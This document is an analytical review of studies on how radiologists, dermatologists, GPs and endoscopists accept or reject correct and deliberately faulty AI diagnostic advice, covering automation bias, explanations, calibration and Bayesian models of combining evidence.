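AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and his colleagues compared the two orders. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with a working AI, and with the AI plus heatmaps of the areas that influenced it. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

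The radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own reading. When they saw it afterward, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). With samples of this size, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The two rates also measure slightly different things. The advice-first rate includes readings in which the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone. The advice-second rate counts only correct answers that the radiologist abandoned, but apparently as a share of all readings, including those in which the first answer was wrong. The radiologists' unaided accuracy on the unaltered cases was 86.2%. If their answers before they saw the wrong advice were correct equally often, they abandoned about 39% of their correct answers.

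Pesapane's team suggests that a safer workflow may need an initial reading without AI. Their own figures give little reason to think this protects against wrong advice, and in the heart-sound experiment of Schlicker and colleagues, participants who answered first did worse with a failing AI. Older research, however, favors an initial reading without AI. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites studies of computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots. In those studies, poor software harmed radiologists' performance when its marks were visible during the reading.

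Some of this deference also occurs with human advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found that radiologists giving a second opinion on mammograms overturned a wrong first reading more readily when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision.

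### Heatmaps and other explanations

In Pesapane's experiment, heatmaps about halved how often radiologists followed wrong advice, to 17.8% when the advice came first and 17.2% when it came second. The least experienced radiologists improved most when the advice came first, with their rate falling from 41.7% to 20.0%.

Heatmaps may help less in practice, for two reasons. The heatmap session came last, after the radiologists had read the same 200 mammograms twice. The researchers also altered the recommendations but, as far as the published account shows, not the heatmaps. A recommendation raised by one category might then appear beside a heatmap with nothing suspicious on it, and the mismatch would reveal the error. When a real AI mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour, its heatmap will normally highlight that tissue and seem to support the mistake.

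Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found much less benefit in a larger experiment. They gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms with a suggestion for each breast, and made 8 of the 30 suggestions wrong. Some saw only the suggestions, some also saw a heatmap, and some saw both a heatmap and a list of the features that supposedly explained the suggestion. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand. In a second study, they showed radiologists videos about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both. Radiologists tended to follow correct and incorrect suggestions alike, whatever explanation or video they had seen.

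The form of an explanation can affect how readily doctors accept advice. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI. For some cases the AI drew a box around the suspicious area, and for others it showed similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was incorrect, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with similar images.

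If every wrong answer was the AI's, d′ was 0.74 with boxes and 0.41 with similar images. The boxes may have helped physicians tell good advice from bad, as well as making them quicker to agree. But both values are lower bounds, so the true difference could be smaller or even reversed. In the Rhode Island experiment, missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% with boxes, even though the AI had wrongly called those images normal and so drew no boxes on them. The researchers suggest that boxes on the other images left the radiologists more attention for these. But the session with boxes always came last in this experiment too.

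### What planted errors can show

Planting errors in AI advice lets researchers test whether wrong advice changes an expert's mind, but it is a poor way to find out what happens once the AI is more accurate than the expert. The simulated AI was right on 70% of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's experiment and 73% of the suggestions in Rezazade Mehrizi's. In Pesapane's, at least 30% of the recommendations were off by a category, and the radiologists were probably more accurate than the AI, since they were right on 86.2% of the unaltered cases when working alone. Sánchez concludes that Dratsch's experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to incorrect advice, but not how large the effect would be in routine screening, where AI makes fewer errors and the decisions have consequences.

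The acceptance rates from these experiments would not carry over to a better AI. Dratsch's very experienced readers roughly matched the AI's score because it was wrong so often. If they kept the same rates for correct and incorrect advice with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would get about 80% of the mammograms right, far fewer than the AI alone. Sensible readers would learn to accept more of its advice, but the experiment can't show whether they would still catch the few remaining errors.

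Researchers could plant fewer errors, but the acceptance rate for wrong advice would then be based on very few judgments. To imitate a better AI, they would also have to put the errors in the cases it would still get wrong, which they can only identify by running such an AI.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a real AI that was more accurate than the readers. Three radiologists, working in pairs, assessed mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without the AI and six weeks later with it. They were right about 74% of the women without the AI and 80% with it, while the AI alone was right about 82%. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed. They also correctly cleared 71 more healthy women.

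The radiologists in that study rarely withdrew findings they were sure of. They withdrew 30% to 48% of the suspicions they had rated in the mildest category, but at most 10% of those in the next category and 1% of those they had rated definitely malignant. An experiment limited to the 39 lost cancers would have shown strong automation bias. But the radiologists made 48 more correct decisions with the AI than without it, although a missed cancer is usually a more serious mistake than an unnecessary recall.

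## Radiologists given a real AI's predictions on chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 professional radiologists a real AI's predictions for chest X-rays, so the radiologists had to catch the AI's own errors rather than planted ones. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The researchers also estimated how an ideal reader would have used the same predictions, to find out where the radiologists went wrong.

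### The experiment

The cases were 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that uses only the image and gives a probability for each finding on a list. For each finding, the radiologists reported their own probability on a slider and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Before they started, they studied the AI's track record and 50 examples of its predictions.

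One group of 159 radiologists each read 60 patient cases once, with 15 in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The readings are public in the Collab-CXR dataset, which other researchers have since reanalysed.

For the correct answers, the study counted a finding as present if five chest specialists from Mount Sinai gave it an average probability above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. On these, the AI had an area under the curve of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. This measures how well the AI or a radiologist separates patients with a finding from those without it, not how well radiologists tell correct advice from incorrect. A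 formula that combined a radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's reached 0.88, so the radiologists' judgments added useful information.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they gave probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. Their average error, the distance between their probability and the panel's answer of 0 or 1, stayed at about 0.23. Agarwal and colleagues do not report acceptance rates or d′ because the radiologists gave probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting an answer. Anyone could estimate both from Collab-CXR by treating probabilities above 50% as a yes.

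### Comparing radiologists with an ideal reader

An ideal Bayesian reader revises her probability by exactly as much as new evidence warrants. Agarwal and colleagues compared such a reader with the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI:

1. They used the radiologist's probability without the AI as a summary of what she had seen for herself.
2. They estimated how often the panel found the condition for each combination of the radiologist's probability and the AI's. If the panel found it in 45% of cases where a radiologist gave 60% and the AI gave 30%, for example, an ideal reader who knew both numbers would answer 45%.
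3. The change from 60% to 45% is how far the AI's prediction should have moved the radiologist.
4. They compared this with how far radiologists actually moved.

They described the actual movement with an equation in log-odds, the logit of each probability:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

For an ideal radiologist, b and d are both 1, and the evidence from the AI is only what its prediction adds to what she already knows.

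The radiologists departed from this ideal in two ways. They gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own reading. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same X-ray. The equation fitted their answers best when the researchers calculated the AI's evidence as if the radiologist had not seen the image.

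A radiologist who gives her own view full weight and moves too little towards the AI's prediction wastes some of its information, but she still moves in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues prove that she can expect to do at least as well as she would without the AI.

The evidence that radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions is also weaker than the evidence that they neglected the overlap. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities for over- and underconfidence, the weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist, but the equation that ignored the overlap still fitted best.

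### Counting the same evidence twice

Ignoring the overlap can make a radiologist misjudge who is right when she and the AI disagree. Suppose that 15% of all patients have an opacity, and that a certain AI score doubles this probability to 30%. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow on an X-ray with this score and, from the image alone, puts the chance of an opacity at 60%. If she treats the score as an independent second opinion, she should raise her estimate to 78%. With the weights from the experiment, she would raise it to only 64%.

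But the AI has processed the same shadow and still given a fairly low score. Suppose that, among X-rays that look this suspicious to her, the AI gives such a score to 10% of those with an opacity and 30% of those without. The score is then evidence against an opacity, and an ideal reader would lower her estimate of the probability of one to 33%. The radiologist has instead treated the score as evidence for an opacity, so she keeps her reading when she should have changed it.

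The radiologists' answers show the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, but an ideal reader would have lowered hers. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist ignored the overlap. In the table, a negative number means the AI reduced the average error.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in radiologists' error with AI | Change for an ideal reader |
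|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than ideal | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Across all the readings, the radiologists' gains and losses roughly cancel out, while an ideal reader would have reduced the average error by about 0.08, or a third. Some of that reduction doesn't come from the AI, because the researchers fitted the ideal reader's probabilities to the panel's answers, which also corrects any over- or underconfidence in the radiologist's own reading.

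Another possible explanation for the radiologists' mistakes is that the AI overstated the risk. In the largest group, its predictions averaged about 31%, apparently for the two main findings, while the panel found these in only about 16% and 13% of patients. If the predictions were this much too high, a radiologist who took them literally would have raised her estimates too often even if she understood the overlap perfectly. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists combined the evidence badly or misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant.

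In theory, ignoring the correlation between a reader's signal and the AI's does more harm as the AI becomes more accurate relative to the reader. In the model Steyvers and colleagues used, a reader whose signal is 80% as strong as the AI's should give the AI's signal 1.25 times the weight of her own if the two are independent. She should give it 1.7 times the weight if their correlation is 0.4, and 2.6 times if it is 0.6. A reader who is less accurate than the AI and ignores the correlation will therefore override the AI too often.

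*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses theoretically how an AI affects people who ignore the overlap between its information and their own. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps them. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, the best choice is always either the person alone or the AI alone. In all three cases, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone unless people learn to use it better.

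### When the AI was unsure or wrong

The AI's predictions helped the radiologists most when it was confident that a finding was absent, and their error fell when it gave a probability below 20%. When it gave a mid-range probability, the radiologists' own probability estimates and follow-up decisions both got worse. The predictions helped radiologists who were unsure without the AI and harmed those who were already confident that a finding was absent.

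The radiologists most needed to discount the AI's uncertain predictions, because those are the most likely to be wrong. The screen showed the AI's probability, so they could see which predictions were uncertain, but they still did worse with these predictions than without them.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would be better to divide the cases between radiologists and the AI than to have radiologists use its predictions. Even where the AI's confident predictions helped radiologists, the AI alone did better than a radiologist who used it. For opacities, if a missed diagnosis were very harmful, then under the best arrangement, radiologists would read about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. An ideal reader would use the AI in many more cases.

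*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 of the radiologists across 15 findings and found that the size of the AI's error on a case affected how much its prediction helped or harmed the radiologist. This suggests that the radiologists didn't reliably recognise bad predictions. If they had, they could have ignored them, however large the error. They may still have told good predictions from bad better than chance, since a radiologist who only partly discounts bad predictions would also be misled more by larger errors.

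### What clinical history added

Clinical history is private information in this experiment because the AI used only the image. The history can change how a radiologist interprets an X-ray. For example, an opacity probably means pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

The history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The AI's effect was about the same with and without the history, so there is no sign that the extra facts helped radiologists judge the AI's predictions.

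Even the 4% depends on how the researchers defined the correct answer. The panel had also read the histories, so its answers may have been closer to those of radiologists who had read them. When the researchers instead used the answers of other participants who had seen only the X-ray as the standard, the history no longer helped, and the AI increased the average error by 0.019. That standard is unfair in the opposite way, because it penalises radiologists who use the history to correct a misleading image.

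### Which radiologists gained from the AI

Yu and colleagues found that a radiologist's unaided skill, surprisingly, did not reliably predict whether the AI would help, even though weaker readers have more errors to correct. Agarwal and colleagues report that 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI on the two main findings.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists in Collab-CXR and found that their accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Martin counted any probability above 50% as a yes. Martin also measured each radiologist's skill on cases other than the one being scored, because otherwise one unusually bad reading without the AI would have made the radiologist seem less skilled and the AI more helpful.

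Radiologists gained more from the AI if they were less accurate or better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to their accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 percentage points less. Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. Both differences are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points.

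Neither trait was a statistically significant predictor by itself (p = 0.052 for accuracy and 0.96 for calibration). More accurate radiologists were probably also better calibrated, so each trait hid the effect of the other. This may be one reason Yu and colleagues found no reliable link with skill.

A radiologist who knows how often she is wrong can better judge who is right when she and the AI disagree. If she is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 90%, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in 69% of their disagreements. If she wrongly believes that she is right 95% of the time, she will think the AI is right in only 32% of their disagreements and will override it far too often.

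Knowing only her overall error rate would help a radiologist choose a better threshold for accepting the AI's advice, but to get better at telling correct advice from incorrect, she has to know where her errors occur. If she is right about 95% of fractures but only 60% of faint opacities, the same AI will be right in 32% of their disagreements about fractures and 86% of those about opacities. If she kept her own answer on fractures and accepted the AI's on opacities, she would accept a larger share of its correct advice than of its incorrect advice.

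Martin's main measure compares only a radiologist's average confidence with her average accuracy, so it can't show whether she knew which of her readings were doubtful. Another of Martin's measures comes closer, by comparing stated probabilities with the panel's answers in each of ten bands. Radiologists who scored better on it also gained more, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The study also shows only an association, because nobody trained the radiologists to be better calibrated, and the better-calibrated ones may have been more careful in general.

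The rise in accuracy is also weak evidence that radiologists could tell good predictions from bad ones. For 13 of the 15 findings, the panel answered "present" only 4.3% of the time on average. Someone who always answered "absent" would have been right about 96% of the time on these findings, compared with about 91% for radiologists who had the clinical history but no AI. The AI could therefore have raised radiologists' accuracy just by making them more reluctant to report a finding.

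### Correct answers from a panel of experts

Agarwal and colleagues relied on a panel because most of the conditions have no definitive test, and doctors usually order follow-up tests only for patients they already suspect of having a disease. They argue that patients would benefit on average from diagnoses closer to the consensus of several experienced specialists, and they describe their results as agreement with the panel rather than with the truth.

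An expert panel is a poor reference standard for an AI that may be more accurate than the panel's members. If the AI detects a real opacity that the panel missed, the study counts the correct prediction as an error. A radiologist who also misses the opacity and rejects the prediction then gets credit for catching an AI error. This makes radiologists look better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones than they are, and the problem grows as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong in 2% of cases and the panel in 3%, with independent errors on yes-or-no questions, about 60% of the AI's apparent errors would be the panel's mistakes.

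Whether the AI did better than the typical radiologist also depends on which answers are counted as correct. When the researchers took the correct answers from the other participants' unaided readings, the AI was better than 43% of radiologists if those participants had seen the clinical history, and 48% if they had not. These two standards agreed with the panel in about 89% of cases. When the researchers used the panel's answers but included only cases where they were clear, the AI was better than 61% of radiologists.

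## Dermatologists and an AI that outperforms them on skin cancer

Unlike the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the smaller *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020) reports how often specialists accepted right and wrong predictions. Twelve board-certified dermatologists looked at images and tried to tell melanomas, which cause most skin cancer deaths, from harmless moles. They got 65.0% of the images right alone and 73.6% with the AI's advice. The AI alone got 81.9% right.

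The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and newer ones now exist. The study is still useful because it shows how the dermatologists responded to correct and incorrect advice, and how confident they and the AI were each time.

### What the dermatologists did when the AI disagreed

Each dermatologist received a different set of 100 magnified skin images, half of them melanomas. Biopsies had established the correct diagnoses. The dermatologists first classified every image without the AI. They then saw the images again with their own earlier answer, the AI's diagnosis and its confidence score. They knew that the AI had been right about 80% of the time in earlier tests.

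| Who was right at first | Share of images | Dermatologist changed answer | AI's displayed confidence | Dermatologist's confidence before and after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55% | 0% | 75% | 68% → 80% |
| Only the AI | 27% | 46% | 65% | 61% → 46% |
| Only the dermatologist | 10% | 39% | 33% | 63% → 48% |
| Neither | 8% | 1% | 36% | 62% → 70% |

When the dermatologists disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 46% of the cases where it was right (95% CI 33% to 58%) and 39% of the cases where it was wrong (95% CI 23% to 56%). That gives a d′ of about 0.18, which is close to chance. The estimate is uncertain because the intervals overlap widely and each dermatologist correctly disagreed with the AI on only about ten images. In these disagreements, the dermatologists may have had no ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, or they may have had a moderate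 ability.

The dermatologists were better at telling correct from incorrect AI advice when all cases were included. Their unaided answers were right on about 67% of the images the AI got right and 56% of those it got wrong. If they had accepted the AI's answer whenever it matched their own, their d′ would have been about 0.58. It would have been 0.77 if their errors had been independent of the AI's, so the overlap in errors made the AI somewhat harder to check.

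| | Acceptance rate when right | Acceptance rate when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements only | 46% | 39% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| All cases, from unaided answers | 67% | 44% | 0.58 | −0.15 |
| All cases, after advice | 82% | 66% | 0.51 | −0.66 |

Seeing the advice made the dermatologists more willing to agree with the AI, but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Maron and colleagues did not report these values of d′ and c, which are calculated from their published averages. Averaging people with different thresholds can make d′ slightly lower than it is for a typical individual.

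In Maron and colleagues' data, the dermatologists' ability to judge when to trust the AI seems to have contributed little to their rise in accuracy, although the researchers partly credit it. The AI was right in 73% of the disagreements, so if the dermatologists had switched the same number of answers at random, they would have gained about 7.5 percentage points, compared with the 8.6 they actually gained. About 30% of their overrides were correct, barely more than the 27% expected if they had chosen at random when to override.

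The 17-point accuracy gap may also be larger than it would be in a clinic. The images came from lesions that doctors had found suspicious enough to biopsy, and the dermatologists could not examine the patient or ask about the lesion's history. The AI had trained on other images from the same archive, and Maron and colleagues expect it to do worse on images from elsewhere.

### The AI's confidence was on the screen

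When the AI disagreed with the dermatologists, its displayed confidence was a useful cue, averaging 65% when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. The dermatologists' own confidence was much less informative. Before seeing the advice, they were on average 61% confident in answers the AI would correctly contradict and 63% confident in answers it would wrongly contradict. Being contradicted then lowered their confidence by about 15 points in both cases.

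We can estimate roughly how much the AI's score could have helped. Suppose the scores for right and wrong advice each followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 29 points, the same as for scores spread evenly over the whole scale. The score alone would then separate right from wrong advice with a d′ of about 1.1, six times the dermatologists' d′. A dermatologist who kept her own answer only when the score was below about 24% would have got around 84% of all the images right, only slightly more than the AI alone but ten percentage points more than the dermatologists did.

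The dermatologists gave the score some weight, as it averaged 63% when they switched to the AI's answer and 54% when they kept their own. But this 9-point difference is small compared with the 32-point difference between right and wrong advice.

The score may have had so little influence because it was hard to interpret. Maron and colleagues converted the AI's probability for its chosen diagnosis to a scale from 0% to 100%. With only two possible diagnoses, that probability is always at least 50%, so a score of 0% presumably meant a toss-up, and a score of 33% meant that the AI gave its diagnosis a probability of about 66%. Mistaking the score for the probability itself doesn't explain the small influence, though. A dermatologist who made that mistake could have taken "melanoma" with a score of 33% to mean that melanoma was unlikely, which would have led her to reject low-scoring advice more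 often.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, suggest that Maron's participants saw scores from an overconfident AI, but the published averages do not support this. If the scale worked as described above, the average score of 65% corresponds to a probability of about 82%, almost exactly the AI's accuracy.

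The dermatologists may have paid more attention to which diagnosis the AI gave. Overlooking a melanoma is usually worse than removing a harmless mole, and 72% of their switches were from benign to malignant. The AI's and dermatologists' sensitivity and specificity imply that the AI diagnosed melanoma in about 61% of the disagreements. The dermatologists therefore switched about half the time when it diagnosed melanoma and about a third of the time when it diagnosed a mole. This caution is sensible, but it doesn't depend on whether the AI is likely to be right.

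They also had little practice with the score. They received their results halfway through the AI-assisted readings, and afterwards they switched in 49% of disagreements, up from 38%. When the AI was right, the rate rose from 39% to 52%. Judging from the rounded counts, it also rose when the AI was wrong, from about 35% to 42%. The feedback may therefore have mostly made them more willing to follow the AI, though the samples are too small to be sure.

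Clinicians in Chanda and colleagues' own experiment were similarly indifferent to the AI's stated certainty. The AI described its evidence for each feature of a lesion as strong or weak. On a scale from 1 to 10, clinicians' trust in its diagnosis averaged 6.95 when it was certain and 6.96 when it was not. Endoscopists in another study, however, did use signs of an AI's confidence.

### Deliberately faulty advice

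*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) reports a larger experiment in which clinicians also responded to an AI's probabilities. The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. They chose among seven diagnoses. When they saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. They were more likely to adopt the AI's first choice if it had a much higher probability than their own choice.

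The researchers then tested 155 participants with faulty advice. They took images that the AI had diagnosed correctly and rearranged its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The participants' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 percentage points with normal advice and fell by a median of 6.3 points with faulty advice. Participants at every level of experience were susceptible, from those with less than a year of practice in examining magnified skin images to those with more than ten years. The most experienced group had only 14 people, so the result is weak evidence about how much experience protects against faulty advice.

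By comparison, the advice in Maron's experiment reduced the dermatologists' accuracy on the AI's natural errors from about 56% to 34%. The tasks differ, but planted errors may have been easier to resist because a random diagnosis from a list of seven can be plainly wrong for the lesion in the picture. They were also harder to catch in one way. An AI usually assigns a higher probability to its diagnosis when it is right, and rearranging the probabilities would have given these high values to wrong diagnoses, misleading participants who had sensibly learned to trust them.

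Tschandl and colleagues also looked at whether participants' confidence protected them, using answer time as a proxy for it. When the AI's first choice contradicted the most experienced participants, they switched in 29.8% of cases if they were confident and 53.9% if they were not. The AI's normal advice improved their accuracy by 13.4 points when they were unsure, but made no clear difference when they were confident, because they were usually already right.

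Tschandl's results suggest that experts can sometimes tell when they need help, even though the confidence ratings of Maron's dermatologists were almost useless when they disagreed with the AI. Tschandl's images included many straightforward lesions that had not needed a biopsy, so the experts' confidence may have reflected real differences in difficulty. The least experienced participants tended to accept advice that contradicted their own diagnosis, even when they were confident.

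### Explanations and trust

An AI's reasons might help dermatologists judge whether its answer is right when they cannot tell from the answer alone. Chanda and colleagues designed an AI to give reasons like a dermatologist's, such as "grey patterns" or "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion", and to outline where it had found them. In their experiment, 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists or dermatologists in training, diagnosed the same images first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation.

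| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI on all images | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and its accuracy on moles, was 81%. The explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the AI by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. Their accuracy also rose slightly, but that rise could easily be due to chance.

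Based on the AI's accuracy and the agreement figures, the clinicians accepted about 80% of its correct diagnoses without explanations and 82% with them. Their d′ on all cases was therefore about 0.52 without explanations and 0.46 with them. The first value is almost the same as for Maron's dermatologists, who had an AI of similar accuracy. The slight fall is not meaningful by itself, but there is no sign that the explanations helped the clinicians recognise errors. The explanations made them a little more willing to agree, and agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by nearly five percentage points, though this was not statistically significant.

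*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result from a later experiment. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with a more accurate version of the AI, which showed only its most confident explanation. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation as well.

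Some of this improvement may have come from the dermatologists getting better at telling the AI's correct advice from its errors. Among the readings with eye-tracking data, their final answers differed from the AI's in 14.5% of cases without explanations and 12.6% with them. Agreement therefore rose by 1.9 points, while accuracy rose by 2.8. On a yes-or-no question, accuracy can rise by more than agreement only if people also reject more of the AI's errors. However, the accuracy and agreement figures come from somewhat different groups of readings, and the dermatologists had always seen the images once before they got the explanations.

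The eye-tracking data also show that the dermatologists looked harder at images when they disagreed with the AI, so they probably didn't reject its advice carelessly. Without explanations, their eyes stopped on an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. However, looking longer at the same image doesn't necessarily reveal whether the dermatologist or the AI is right.

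### General practitioners

General practitioners (GPs) usually see a suspicious mole before a dermatologist does, and they have less experience to check the AI's advice against. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) showed 50 GPs ten skin lesions with short patient histories. The GPs gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI. The AI was right about eight lesions, but it misdiagnosed one cancer as benign and one benign lesion as cancer.

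The GPs' accuracy on the eight lesions with correct advice rose from about 60% to 75%. On the two with incorrect advice, it fell from 46% to 22%. Micocci and colleagues also compared each GP's answers on these two lesions before and after the advice, and concluded that only 10% of the GPs could reject a wrong diagnosis.

The GPs accepted about 75% of the AI's correct diagnoses and at most 78% of its incorrect ones, so they may have been no better than chance at telling them apart. Two lesions are too few for a reliable estimate, and the GPs knew they were taking part in a simulation.

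The GPs who resisted the wrong advice were more likely to use a dermatoscope, the handheld magnifier that dermatologists use, and were more confident in dermatology. When the AI was right, they did not do significantly better than the other GPs. This is consistent with knowledge of skin lesions mattering most when the advice is wrong, but the group that resisted it included only about five GPs.

### How newer AI compares with dermatologists

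More recent studies have not settled whether dermatologists can recognise the errors of a better AI. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) tested PanDerm, a newer kind of AI, with 41 clinicians. With its help, their accuracy on seven diagnoses rose from 69% to 80%, while PanDerm alone was right 81% of the time. The least skilled clinicians gained 17 percentage points and the most skilled gained 6. But the clinicians would have scored 81% by copying every answer, so the improvement does not show whether they could tell PanDerm's errors from its correct answers.

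AI has a smaller lead in clinics than in these experiments, if it has one at all. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies that had followed patients as they came in. Balanced accuracy was 78.3% for AI and 77.4% for dermatologists. The AI systems in these studies were all of the older type that Maron and colleagues used, so newer ones may do better. In a large German study, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024), the AI outperformed dermatologists, but the review left out those AI results because the researchers had run the AI on the images afterwards.

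The gap between AI and doctors also depends on the doctor's expertise. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) found that AI detected 86.3% of skin cancers and expert dermatologists 84.2%. In comparisons with generalists, AI detected 92.5% and the generalists 64.6%, though the generalists correctly cleared more of the benign lesions. These figures compare clinicians with AI working alone, so they don't measure how well clinicians use its advice. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, mistakenly presents the differences as improvements that clinicians made with AI assistance.

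Developers may design an AI to raise many false alarms so that it misses fewer cancers. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) followed 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The AI was highly sensitive to cancer, but its diagnosis matched the laboratory's in only 28.6% of cases. It could label a lesion melanoma even when it gave melanoma a low probability. Dermatologists who work with such a system have good reason to reject many of its diagnoses, and they need to know that it was designed this way.

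Only one of the 11 studies in Laiouar-Pedari's review measured how accurate dermatologists were with an AI's help in the clinic. Its 22 dermatologists detected 84.2% of melanomas alone and 91.9% with the AI, while the AI alone detected 81.6%. With the AI, they correctly ruled out melanoma in 83.7% of the other lesions, up from 72.1% but below the AI's 88.9%. Their balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 87.8% with the AI, higher than the AI's 85.3%. Unlike Maron's dermatologists, they saw their patients in person, so they had information the AI lacked, which may have helped them decide when to overrule it.

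## Endoscopists and an AI of similar accuracy

The AI in Maron's study was 17 percentage points more accurate than the dermatologists, who hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones when they disagreed with it. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) tested an AI with a much smaller advantage in accuracy and concluded that doctors can tell its good advice from its bad.

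The doctors were endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera and look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so a doctor who can recognise adenomas on sight can leave many harmless polyps alone. Ten of the 21 participants were experts with at least five years' experience of colonoscopy, and the other 11 had each performed fewer than 500. They diagnosed 504 video clips, each showing one lesion, in two sessions at least two weeks apart. In the first session, the software only drew a box around the lesion. In the second, it also displayed "adenoma", "non-adenoma" or a notice that it had no prediction, and the display could change from frame to frame. The correct answers came from laboratory examination of the tissue.

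*A novel AI device for real-time optical characterization of colorectal polyps* (Biffi, Salvagnini and colleagues, 2022) tested the same AI and endoscopists on nearly the same lesions. When undecided answers were excluded, the AI was right 84.8% of the time, the experts 82.2% and the non-experts 74.9%.

### What the odds ratios measure

Reverberi and colleagues report that correct AI advice multiplied an endoscopist's odds of making a correct diagnosis by 3.48, which would raise an 80% chance of being right to 93%, for example. Incorrect advice divided the odds by 1.85, which would lower a 50% chance to 35%.

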